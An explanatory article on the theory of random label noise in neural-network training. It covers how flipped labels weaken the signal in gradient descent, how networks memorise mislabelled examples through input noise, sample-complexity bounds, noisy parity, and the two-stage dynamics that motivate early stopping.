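# How randomly flipped labels steer gradient descent towards noise and spurious features

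## What are flipped labels and spurious directions?

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. Its simplest form is the random flip, where a wrong label replaces the true one purely by chance. Neural networks learn through many small corrections, a method called gradient descent. Random flips first weaken the push towards the true pattern. Later, they strongly push the network to fit each wrong label using whatever detail of the input distinguishes that example from the others.

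### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose a program sorts photographs into cows and camels. Its training data are n photographs, each with a label y that is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The model is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It gives each photograph x a score f(x), where a positive score means "cow" and a negative score means "camel". The margin, y·f(x), is the label multiplied by the score. It is positive when the model's answer matches the label, and when they match, a more decisive score gives a larger margin.

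The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). It is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at +3, and 3.05 at −3. The loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, and for a confident mistake it is roughly proportional to the model's confidence. Gradient descent averages this loss over the training set, computes the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. This procedure repeats, often many thousands of times, without distinguishing correct labels from incorrect ones.

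Many changes to the weights lower the training loss. Some make the score depend more on the shape of the animal, which also determines the true label of new photographs. Others make it depend on the grass or sand behind the animal, or on an odd cloud in a single picture. These others are called spurious directions because they lower the training loss without using the part of the input that determines the true label. Modern networks have many spurious directions because they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples, and can usually reach a low training loss in many ways.

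### Kinds of flips

Symmetric flips change each example's label with the same probability p, called the flip rate. With K classes, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) divides p equally among the wrong classes, so each has probability p/(K−1). Asymmetric flips have a separate rate for each class. For example, if an annotator labels one in five camels as cows but almost never labels a cow as a camel, the flip rate is 0.2 for camels and nearly 0 for cows. Theorists usually keep both rates below one half, so that most labels in each class are still correct.

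Flips can also depend on the input. For example, a distant animal in fog is more likely to be mislabeled than one in close-up. Islam and colleagues consider this the realistic case, since annotators make more mistakes on hard examples.

With both symmetric and asymmetric flips, once the true class is known, the photograph contains no further clue to whether its label was flipped. Much of the theory relies on this property. With no rule about flips to learn, a network can match the wrong labels only by memorising individual examples. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization*, checked this with a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured how much the network's predictions revealed about the observed labels beyond the true class. This quantity rose during training for the training digits but stayed near zero for held-out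 digits with freshly drawn flips.

A published flip rate can be higher than the fraction of labels that are actually wrong, because some experiments draw the replacement label from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, one replacement in ten leaves the label unchanged, so a stated rate of 50% means p = 0.45.

Flips also differ in timing. Fixed flips happen once, before training, so a mislabelled photograph keeps the same wrong label on every pass through the data. Redrawn flips are chosen again at every training step. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, multiply each label at each step by a random sign that is −1 with probability p. A cow photograph labelled "camel" at one step will probably be labelled "cow" at the next, so no wrong label stays in place long enough to be memorised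 in the ordinary way, and redrawn flips can even help learning. From here on, "flips" on its own means fixed flips.

### Where wrong labels come from

Labels can be wrong because annotators make mistakes, instructions are unclear, or automatic labelling relies on shortcuts. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They attribute much of the error to minimally trained crowd workers and to the practice of typically labelling an image with the search query that had retrieved it. One photograph of a sidewinder was labelled as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that a non-expert can barely tell apart from it.

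The rate depends on who does the relabelling. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) excluded images the new annotators were unsure about and found a rate of 11.1%, compared with 15.7% under an older relabelling of the same images. Both figures are for the validation set, which is used for testing, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set.

Human labelling mistakes, such as confusing two similar snakes, are also far from random. Random flips are an idealisation that makes the mathematics tractable, so results about them only partly apply to human mistakes.

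### Networks that fit random labels

Neural networks can fit wrong labels, which removes one reason to hope that such labels do limited damage. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An image network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on this training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels, training accuracy reached 95.20%. The researchers had not retuned the training settings for the random labels in either case.

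They also randomised varying proportions of the CIFAR-10 labels. Each time, the networks interpolated the training data, meaning that they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels but stayed below chance level until nearly all of them were random. So the networks learned what remained of the true pattern while also fitting the wrong labels. Standard methods for limiting overfitting did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels, although AlexNet, one of the older networks, failed to fit them when the team added a penalty on large weights.

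The finding has held up and extends to human labelling errors. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had fitted 99–100% of their wrong labels, including real annotation errors in a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people.

### The signal-plus-noise model

How can a network give the answer "camel" for one photograph of a cow and still recognise other cows? Most of the theory answers with a deliberately simple model of the data. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, set it up as follows:

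1. Draw the true label y, +1 or −1 with equal chance. Flip it with probability p to get the observed label.
2. Draw a vector ξ of d independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Build the input from two patches in random order. One is y·μ, where μ is a vector that stays the same for the whole dataset. The other is ξ.

The patch y·μ is the signal. In the photographs, it represents the animal's shape, with +μ for a cow and −μ for a camel. The patch ξ is the input noise, which represents everything specific to one picture and unrelated to the animal, such as pebbles, clouds and camera grain. Input noise is different from label noise, which flips the observed label but leaves both patches unchanged. A flipped cow photograph therefore still contains +μ but has the label −1.

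The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of μ divided by the typical length of ξ, which is σ√d. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang et al., 2025) reports a simulation with n = 100 examples, d = 2,000, σ = 1, a signal of length 20 and p = 0.1. A typical input-noise vector has length 44.7, so the SNR is about 0.45. The signal vector is shorter, but all 100 examples share it.

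### Why input noise can serve as a tag

In high dimensions, two independent noise vectors are almost certain to be nearly at right angles. Their dot product is a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is σ²√d. The dot product of a noise vector with itself is a sum of d squares, which add up to about σ²d. The cosine of the angle between two noise vectors is therefore around 1/√d. For d = 2,000 that is 0.022, which puts the angle within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. Even the largest cosine among the 4,950 pairs from 100 examples seldom exceeds 0.1.

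Kou and colleagues prove a version that holds for all pairs at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every noise vector's squared length lies between σ²d/2 and 3σ²d/2, and the inner product of any two different noise vectors is at most 2σ²√(d·log(6n²/δ)) in absolute value. The noise vectors are also nearly orthogonal to μ.

This makes memorisation possible. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. If we add a multiple of the first photograph's noise vector to the weights, scaled so that this photograph's score drops by 1, every other photograph's score moves by only about 0.02, up or down at random, and the signal's contribution moves by about 0.01. Gradient descent can therefore use the noise vector to change the answer for one photograph while barely affecting the rest.

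Tags interfere with each other a little. With all 100 in use, each photograph collects small leftovers from the other 99, which typically total about √(n/d) = 0.22, compared with 1 from its own tag. Proofs have to cover the worst case, where the leftovers all add up, so they assume d is well above n². The simulation by Han and colleagues does not meet that condition (n² is 10,000 and d is only 2,000), but its network still went on to fit flipped examples.

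Real photographs are not Gaussian vectors, and two photographs of the same herd share much of their detail. But a result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the same reasoning still applies. Their network started to fit arbitrary labels sooner when the inputs were random pixels than when they were natural images. They think this is because random inputs lie further apart, which makes them easier to label individually.

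### Three ways to be pulled in a wrong direction

Researchers use similar words for three different problems, and flips do not affect them all alike.

Memorisation pulls the weights towards the input noise of single examples. The network learns, for instance, that the photograph with a particular arrangement of pebbles is a "camel". A flipped label encourages this because the signal in the photograph points to the other answer. If the signal is weak enough, a network may fit even correct labels using the noise in each example.

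A spurious feature is a property that many examples share and that goes with the label in the training data without determining it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In the paper's example, most cows are pictured on grass and most camels on sand. Even if every label is correct, a network trained on these pictures can learn to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and then misclassify cows on a sandy beach.

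The signal-plus-noise model has no spurious feature, such as grass or sand, because ξ is independent of the label. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) includes one in its data. Each input consists of an animal vector and a background vector 100 times as large, and the background matches the animal in 95 to 99% of cases. Models trained on these data in the ordinary way had error rates of 40 to 47% once the backgrounds were shuffled. Much larger models also rely on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and reports that its typical answer for desert backgrounds, averaged over all the objects pictured there, was "Arabian camel".

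Researchers use these terms loosely. Han and colleagues, for example, also call memorised input noise a spurious feature. Input noise and spurious features need separate names because they fail in different ways. A tag belongs to one training photograph, while grass often appears behind new animals too.

The third problem is bias that remains even with unlimited data. Training on flipped labels minimises the average loss against the observed labels, and the model that does best on those may not do best on the true ones. Suppose that 60% of a certain kind of blurred photograph show cows and the rest show camels, and that annotators flip 30% of cow labels and no camel labels. Only 42% of these photographs are then labelled "cow", so the best answer by the observed labels is "camel". If annotators flipped 30% of both labels, 54% would be labelled "cow", and the best answer would still be "cow",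 but with less confidence. The error in the asymmetric case doesn't depend on a tag or background, and collecting more photographs with the same flips only makes the estimate of 42% more precise.

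## What does a flipped label do to one gradient step?

A model with all its weights at zero gives every photograph a score of 0. We can work out the first gradient step from there by hand, and its formula separates a flipped label's effect on the signal from its effect on the input noise.

### The first step

A linear model scores an input from the signal-plus-noise data with a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x. If the model applies the same weights to both patches and adds the results, the input is effectively the sum of the patches, x = yμ + ξ. The observed label ỹ equals y on a clean example and −y on a flipped one.

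An example with margin m contributes ỹx/(1 + e^m) to the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights. At zero weights every margin is 0, so the factor 1/(1 + e^m) is 1/2 for every example, clean or flipped. (In later steps the examples no longer count equally.) The first step therefore moves the weights from zero to η/2 times the average of ỹx, and this average has two parts:

average of ỹx = (average of ỹy)·μ + average of ỹξ

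The product ỹy is +1 for a clean example and −1 for a flipped one. Its average is the clean fraction minus the flipped fraction, which we expect to be (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The factor 2 appears because a flipped photograph subtracts a copy of μ instead of adding one, a difference of two copies. So the signal part of the step is about (1 − 2p)μ.

At the first step, flips shrink the signal part but leave the size of the noise part unchanged. A flip reverses the sign of that example's ξ, but a Gaussian vector with its sign reversed has the same distribution. The average of n such vectors therefore has length about σ√(d/n), whatever the value of p.

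When cows and camels are equally common but their labels flip at different rates, the factor is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. An annotator who mislabels one camel in five and no cows therefore weakens the signal as much as symmetric flips at p = 0.1.

The gradient in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* splits the same way, even though the model is a two-layer network. Each example's signal term has the factor ỹy, and its noise term has the factor ỹ alone. But each neuron passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, so an example's noise vector changes only the neurons that are active on it.

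### A worked example

The simulation described earlier had n = 100, d = 2,000, σ = 1 and a signal of length 20. The noise part of the first step therefore has length √20, about 4.5. The signal part has length 20 without flips and 16 at p = 0.1. The two parts are equally long when 1 − 2p is about 0.22, which is near p = 0.39.

| Wrong labels out of 100 | Length of signal part | Length of noise part | Angle between the step and μ | Accuracy on new examples |
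|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.5 | 13° | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 16 | 4.5 | 16° | nearly 100% |
| 25 | 10 | 4.5 | 24° | nearly 100% |
| 39 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 45° | nearly 100% |
| 45 | 2 | 4.5 | 66° | nearly 100% |
| 49 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 85° | about 95% |

In the last column, the model makes almost no mistakes even with 39 wrong labels, when half of the step's squared length is input noise. This is because a new photograph comes with fresh noise, which is almost at right angles to the noise in the weights. If we leave out the common factor η/2, the signal part of the weights raises a new cow's score by 0.22 × 400 = 88. The learned noise randomly raises or lowers the score by about 4.5, and the overlap between the new photograph's noise and μ adds another random change of about 4.5. Together, these typically change the score by about 6.3. The model would be wrong only if the random change were 14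 times its typical size.

The task is easy by design, since the signal is 20 times as large as the input noise along μ. Real images don't have such a clean signal, and a weaker one would leave a much smaller margin for error.

The table also shows how many labels are actually wrong, because in a small training set that fraction can differ from p. At p = 0.45, about one in seven training sets of 100 examples has more wrong labels than right ones. In those sets, the first step points away from the signal, and the model confuses cows with camels. So with a signal this strong, the main danger of a high flip rate is that most of the labels end up wrong by chance.

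### Following one flipped photograph

Consider a cow in the training set with the label "camel", at p = 0.1. After the first step, and again without the factor η/2, its margin is approximately

−(1−2p)‖μ‖² + σ²d/n = −320 + 20 = −300

The first term comes from the signal, which this photograph shares with all the others. The model has learned from the other photographs of cows and camels to associate +μ with "cow", which raises this photograph's score by 0.8 × 400 = 320. Since its label is −1, its margin falls by 320.

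The second term comes from the photograph's own noise vector. That vector makes up only one hundredth of the average, but its dot product with itself is about σ²d = 2,000, so it contributes about 20. It enters the average with the sign of the observed label, so it raises the margin whether or not that label is correct. This is the tag described earlier, and it has an effect after just one step. A clean photograph gets the same 20 on top of +320, for a margin of about 340.

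Chance overlaps make both figures approximate. The photograph's noise is not exactly at right angles to μ, which shifts the margin by about 16 in either direction, and the noise of the other 99 photographs adds about 4.5. Neither effect is nearly large enough to make the model predict the wrong label, so it still classifies the mislabelled cow as a cow.

In general, whether the first step ignores a typical flip or fits it depends on which of the two terms is larger. Dividing the first by the second gives

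(1−2p)·n·‖μ‖²/(σ²d) = (1−2p)·n·SNR²

When the value is above 1, the shared signal outweighs the flipped example's own noise, and the example stays on the side of its true label. Below 1, the noise is stronger and the model fits the flipped label at once. In the worked example the value is 0.8 × 100 × 0.2 = 16. Bringing it below 1 would take a p above 0.475, fewer examples or a weaker signal. Close to 1, chance overlaps determine which flipped labels the step fits.

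A model can fit the flips this early and still predict well. If the signal is shortened from 20 to 4 and everything else stays the same, (1−2p)·n·SNR² is 0.64. A typical flipped example now has a margin of −12.8 + 20 = +7.2, and the first step fits about 90% of the flips. On a new photograph, the signal contributes 12.8 in the right direction against random contributions of about 5.5, which gives an accuracy of about 99%. The learned noise contributes 20 on the photograph it came from but only about 4.5, with a random sign, on any other.

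Proofs exist for richer models too. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) shows that a small attention model can fit its flipped labels harmlessly after two large gradient steps if the SNR is at least of order 1/√n, or equivalently if n·SNR² is at least of order 1. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves harmless fitting for two-layer networks at the end of training.

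### Why noisy labels cost 1/(1−2p)² as many examples

More data can make up for the lost signal. The signal part of the first step is proportional to 1 − 2p, and the noise part shrinks as 1/√n. To get the same signal-to-noise ratio as with clean labels, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1−2p)². That factor is about 1.6 at p = 0.1, 4 at p = 0.25, 25 at p = 0.4 and 100 at p = 0.45.

A longer signal would also help. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves a theorem about the classifier that gradient descent approaches after long training. When p is close to one half and the input noise has the same spread σ in every direction, the theorem requires a signal longer than a constant times σ/(1−2p).

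The squared factor is much older than this work on neural networks, and has little to do with gradients. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird derived it in 1988 for a learner that picks, from N candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest observed labels. The true rule disagrees with a fraction p of them. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs disagrees with p(1−ε) + (1−p)ε, which equals p + ε(1−2p). So the flips have narrowed the gap between the two rules from ε to ε(1−2p). Telling two frequencies apart takes a number of examples proportional to one over the square of the gap between them, and Angluin and Laird's bound has that form:

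n ≥ 2·ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1−2p)²)

Here δ is the allowed probability of choosing a rule whose error is ε or more. For a million candidate rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 24,000 examples at p = 0.1 and 380,000 at p = 0.4.

The bound gives the number of examples that is enough, but not the time it takes to search through the candidates. Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, from the 1990s, deals with computing time for a large family of methods. A statistical-query learner works only from averages over the data distribution, such as the average of y times some function of x, each accurate to within a tolerance τ. Flips multiply the average of y·g(x) by 1 − 2p for every function g, so if p is known, dividing the observed average by 1 − 2p recovers the clean one. The division also magnifies sampling error, so each query needs about 1/(τ²(1−2p)²) examples. A method of this kind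 that is fast on clean labels stays fast on flipped ones as long as p is not too close to one half.

The first gradient step is very nearly such a query, because it uses only the average of ỹx. But later steps on a fixed training set can depart from the model. The average over 100 photographs contains their individual noise vectors as well as an estimate of the signal, and repeated steps on the same photographs can exploit those vectors.

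### When flips make an easy problem intractable

Flips can do far more harm when the rule can't be detected from simple averages. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even. The learner has to find the set.

With clean labels, finding the secret set is easy. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, where the unknowns indicate which positions belong to the set. Slightly more than d examples are usually enough to determine the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to isolate each unknown, solves the system in about d³ operations.

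Flips spoil the method because errors build up when equations are added. The sum of k equations has the right label with probability 1/2 + (1−2p)^k/2, so the shrinkage factor 1−2p now applies once per equation. At p = 0.1, a sum of 50 equations is right 50.0007% of the time, and it would take around five billion such sums to tell that from a coin toss. Looking for a batch without flips doesn't work either, because with 500 bits, the chance that a batch of 500 examples has no wrong labels is about 1 in 10^23.

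The examples still contain enough information to identify the true parity. Any wrong parity disagrees with the true one on exactly half of all inputs, so ε = 1/2, and there are N = 2^500 candidates. Angluin and Laird's bound then gives about 4,400 examples for 99% confidence at p = 0.1, but their learner would have to compare all 2^500 candidates.

This problem is called learning parity with noise (LPN). The best-known general method, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, searches a huge pool of examples for small groups whose inputs almost cancel, so it has to add fewer labels. Its running time is 2^O(d/log d), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as far faster than brute force "but still far from polynomial".

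Gradient descent struggles with parity for a different reason, which applies even without flips. If the bits are written as ±1 and the secret set has at least two positions, the average of yx over all inputs is exactly zero, so the first step of a linear model has no signal part even when every label is right. More generally, any statistical-query method for learning arbitrary parities needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially small tolerance, a classical theorem that *From Approximation to Emergence* also covers. Parity is therefore a poor guide to how much flips slow down gradient descent on photographs, where the signal appears in averages. Parity does show that the 1/(1−2p)² factor applies only to the number of examples, and that the computation needed can grow by much more when the fast method relies on every label being exact.

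Nobody has proved that noisy parity is intractable. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual conjecture that, for a fixed flip rate between 0 and 1/2, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once d is large. In September 2026, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* still listed polynomial-time learning of noisy parities as an open question.

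Theorists have been trying to find stronger support for the conjecture. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) derives the hardness of random instances from an assumption about the hardest instances of two problems on error-correcting codes. The result applies to flip rates that fall with the number of bits d as d^(−α), for any constant α below 1. This includes the rate of about 1/√d on which one well-known public-key encryption scheme depends. Hardness at these low rates implies hardness at a constant rate, because anyone who could solve the noisier problem could solve the cleaner one by first flipping extra labels.

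A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT (the problem of satisfying many small logical constraints at once) takes exponential time in the number of variables n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes how algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it that October with a running time of 2^O(n·log log n/√log n). That is still far from polynomial, and its exponent grows faster than the d/log d already known for noisy parity. The result does not contradict the LPN conjecture, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

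## How does training move from learning the signal to memorising the flips?

Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by its loss weight, 1/(1 + e^margin), which is near 0 when the model confidently agrees with the label and near 1 when it confidently disagrees. At the first gradient step, every example has the same weight. As the model learns the signal, it agrees more with the clean labels and less with the flipped ones, so the clean examples lose influence and the flipped ones gain it. Eventually, the few flipped examples affect the gradient more than the many clean ones.

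### Where the push along the signal reverses

Suppose 10 of 100 training photographs have flipped labels, and the model has so far learned only the signal. It gives every cow a score of s and every camel a score of −s, so clean examples have a margin of s and flipped ones a margin of −s.

| Output s | Loss weight, one clean example | Loss weight, one flipped example | All 90 clean | All 10 flipped | Net push along the signal |
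|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 45.0 | 5.0 | +40.0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 24.2 | 7.3 | +16.9 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 10.7 | 8.8 | +1.9 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 4.3 | 9.5 | −5.3 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.6 | 9.9 | −9.3 |

At an output of 3, the flipped tenth has more than twice the total weight of the clean nine tenths, and the next step weakens the signal instead of strengthening it. The two sides balance where

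(1 − p)/(1 + e^s) = p/(1 + e^(−s))

The right-hand side equals p·e^s/(1 + e^s), so e^s = (1 − p)/p, and the balance point is s = log((1 − p)/p). This is about 4.6 at p = 0.01, 2.2 at p = 0.1, 1.4 at p = 0.2 and 0.4 at p = 0.4, so the turn comes sooner when more labels are flipped. If the steps are very small, the output levels off as it nears the balance point. Larger steps can carry it past that point, and the flipped examples then push it back.

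Under the logistic loss, a score of s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the label is "cow". At the balance point, s = 2.2, this probability is 0.9, which matches the fraction of cows in this training set that are labelled correctly. A model that could use only the signal would have an average loss of 0.325 at this point, and no other output would give a lower one. To reduce the loss further, the model has to tell the flipped photographs apart from the rest, and in the signal-plus-noise model it can do that only by using the input noise.

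In the linear worked example, the first gradient step has a signal part of length 8 and a noise part of length 2.2, including the loss weight of 1/2. At the balance point, the clean and flipped copies of μ cancel, so the signal part is zero. The noise part still has length 1.3, because the noise vectors are nearly at right angles to one another and don't cancel. Flipped examples supply 90% of its squared length. The gradient now pushes only towards input noise, less strongly than at the start, and mostly to fit the wrong labels.

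Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found a similar balance in a real network. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed to a random wrong class, and computed the gradient separately for clean and flipped examples. Between epochs 15 and 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the flipped tenth contributed about as much to the gradient's length as all the clean examples combined. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 in every layer for most of epochs 10 to 30, when the network was learning the flipped labels. In the linear worked example, the same cosine at the balance point is about −0.79, though the close match is partly luck because that figure depends on the signal's length.

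*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) had already attributed memorisation to this shift of influence and proposed changing the training loss to counter it.

### A network split into signal and noise coefficients

The argument so far treats the signal as a single number and says little about what happens after the turn. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* follows a small neural network through the whole of training. The network has two groups of R neurons. One group raises the score, towards "cow", and the other lowers it, towards "camel". Each neuron has a weight vector w, takes its dot product with each of the two patches, replaces negative results with zero, and adds what is left. Replacing negatives with zero is the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The score is the average output of the cow group minus that of the camel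 group:

f(x) = average over cow neurons of [ReLU(w·yμ) + ReLU(w·ξ)] − average over camel neurons of [ReLU(w·yμ) + ReLU(w·ξ)]

The network is convolutional in that each neuron applies the same weights to both patches. The weights start at small random values, and every training step uses the full training set.

Each gradient step can only add multiples of μ and of the training photographs' noise vectors to a neuron's weights, because the inputs contain nothing else. At any time, then, we can write the weight vector as

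w = w(0) + j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

Here w(0) is the random start, and j is +1 for a cow neuron and −1 for a camel neuron. The number γ is the neuron's signal coefficient, and ρᵢ is its noise coefficient for photograph i. Each neuron has one γ and n values of ρ, all zero at the start. Dividing by the squared lengths makes γ roughly the neuron's learned response to its own class's signal, and ρᵢ roughly its learned response to the noise in photograph i.

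Writing gᵢ for the loss weight of example i, one gradient step changes the coefficients as follows:

- **Signal:** γ changes by (η‖μ‖²/(nR)) × (sum of gᵢ over clean examples − sum of gᵢ over flipped examples). Both sums include only the examples whose signal patch activates the neuron.
- **Noise:** ρᵢ changes by (η‖ξᵢ‖²/(nR)) × gᵢ if ξᵢ activates the neuron. The change is upward in the group that matches the observed label and downward in the other group.

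The signal update is a difference between two sums, so it can change sign, as in the table. The noise update has a single term, so in the group that matches the observed label, a noise coefficient can only grow, and it grows fastest while the network still misclassifies that example. In the other group, the coefficient soon stops changing, because a neuron whose response to ξᵢ has turned negative outputs zero and receives no further updates from that example.

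The margins then take a simple form, up to a small error:

- clean example: margin ≈ average γ + average ρᵢ
- flipped example: margin ≈ average ρᵢ − average γ

The noise coefficient ρᵢ is averaged over the group that matches the observed label, and the signal coefficient γ over the group that matches the true class. Both coefficients support the label on a clean photograph, but they oppose each other when the label is flipped. The network then fits the wrong label once the photograph's own noise coefficient exceeds the signal coefficient.

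### What the theorems assume

The theorems concern large n and d, and they require both the flip rate and n·SNR² to be "of constant order", meaning that they stay between fixed positive limits as n and d grow. The flip rate may differ between the two classes but must be below one half in each.

n·SNR² matters because the previous section's ratio, (1−2p)·n·SNR², compares the shared signal's effect on a flipped example with the effect of that example's own noise. The same ratio applies to this network early in training, when the loss weights are still close to 1/2 and about half of the neurons respond to any given noise vector. Kou and colleagues study networks of the same type in which n·SNR² shrinks towards zero. Noise then dominates from the start, the network fits clean and flipped examples alike, and the loss weights stay within a constant factor of one another, so the reversal does not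 happen. When n·SNR² is a large enough constant, the signal has the larger effect at first, but the effect of the noise stays close enough in size to catch up.

The other requirements are more routine. As in the other proofs, d must be at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors. The signal must be clearly longer than σ, the number of neurons must grow with log n, and the initial weights and learning rate must be small.

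A flip rate of "constant order" can still be very small. To show that the requirements for the first stage can all be met together, Han and colleagues choose example values under which n·SNR² lies between 5.24 and 5.49 and the flip rates are below about 0.6%. Other choices would shift these limits, which come from bounding each term by its worst case. Their experiments use flip rates of 10% and more, so they test whether the result extends beyond what the proof covers.

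### Stage I: the network fits the clean examples

Stage I lasts on the order of nR/(ησ²d) steps, the time an example's own noise coefficient takes to reach a constant size. With the proof's example values, every loss weight stays at 0.4 or more throughout, so no margin rises above about 0.41. The examples still count almost equally, and each step is much the same as the first.

At the end of Stage I, the theorem guarantees that:

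- every neuron's signal coefficient is larger than every noise coefficient,
- the network classifies all clean examples correctly, and
- it assigns all flipped examples to their true class.

The network therefore matches the observed labels on 100% of clean examples and 0% of flipped ones, although the training data doesn't indicate which are which.

Very wide networks need a different kind of analysis, but they begin training in a similar way. In *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023), a network learned to tell handwritten sevens from nines at a noise level of 0.4. At first its error fell on the clean digits and rose on the mislabelled ones. The paper also proves that label noise changes the gradient descent update only by lowering the learning rate, much as the factor 1 − 2p shrinks the signal part of the first step.

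Networks do not always fit the clean labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with the full dataset at every step. These networks began to fit the flipped labels slightly before the clean ones.

The reversal comes after Stage I. By the end of that stage, the network's margins have reached only about 0.41, while the balance point is above 5 for flip rates as low as the proof's example values require.

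### Stage II: the network fits the flips

Stage II can last about 1/ε times as long as Stage I, where ε is the target training loss. By the theorem, the average training loss reaches ε or less at some step, however small ε is. At that step the network still classifies every clean example correctly. But on a set of flipped examples that makes up a constant fraction of the training set, the average noise coefficient has overtaken the average signal coefficient, and the network outputs the wrong label.

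The theorem also gives a test error of at least half the smaller flip rate, but only for test examples that contain noise vectors from the training set. A memorised tag can therefore also mislead the network on new photographs that carry it.

The proof first shows that the loss must fall, by comparing the network's weights with a reference set that fits every observed label through noise alone. Each neuron's reference weights are its starting weights plus 5·log(2/ε) times ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖² for every photograph whose observed label matches the neuron's group. If L is the current training loss, one gradient step reduces the squared distance to the reference weights by at least η(L − ε). This distance is finite at the end of Stage I and cannot drop below zero, so the loss cannot stay well above ε for ever. The reference weights serve only to guarantee that a low loss is achievable, and the network need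 not reach them. In high dimensions, such weights always exist.

Memorisation then follows by contradiction. If a flipped example's noise coefficient has not overtaken the signal, its margin is about zero or lower, so its loss is about log 2 = 0.69 or higher. If a fixed fraction τ of the training set stayed in this position, the average loss could never fall much below 0.69τ. But the first part of the proof shows that the average loss can become as small as we like. The same arithmetic also gives a result that goes beyond the theorem. Once the average loss is below 0.69/n, no example can have a negative margin, so the network has fitted every flip. With 100 photographs, that happens by the time the loss reaches 0.0069.

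The signal coefficient γ can fall during Stage II, because the flipped examples may have more total weight than the clean ones. As γ shrinks, the margins of clean examples drop and their loss weights rise, while the opposite happens to flipped examples. If the flip rate is small enough, the clean examples regain the larger total weight and stop the fall before γ reaches zero.

A simplified case shows why γ cannot reach zero. If it did, each example's margin would come only from its own noise coefficient. Flipped examples have had larger loss weights for most of training, so their noise coefficients are at least as large as those of the clean examples, and their loss weights would therefore be no larger. Since clean examples are also the majority, the net push along the signal would be positive.

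As the network memorises the flipped examples, they also lose their influence on the signal. Suppose that p = 0.1, the signal output is 3, and a clean photograph's own noise adds 0.5 to its margin. The flipped examples outweigh the clean ones until their own noise adds about 4 to each of their margins. After that, the clean examples outweigh the flipped ones and the signal can grow again. The network therefore ends up with a signal that works on new photographs and tags that override it on particular training photographs. The fact that the network learns these tags doesn't establish whether they do any harm on new data.

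Han and colleagues also analyse the same network without flips. No example then reduces the signal coefficient, and the ratio of that coefficient to the sum of the noise coefficients stays roughly constant, at order SNR². The network still learns some input noise, since each photograph's ξ helps to fit its label, but noise and signal never oppose each other on a training example. If n·SNR² is above a certain constant, the test error at the end of training is exponentially small in d/n.

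### Stopping early and picking out the clean examples

The two stages explain why two common remedies can work. One is early stopping, which means ending training before the loss has converged. If training ends with Stage I, the test error is at most

exp(−d/(C′n))

for some constant C′. Since d is at least of order n², the exponent grows at least in proportion to n, and the error soon becomes negligible. This holds even for test photographs that reuse noise vectors from the training set, because at that point the signal coefficient still exceeds every noise coefficient.

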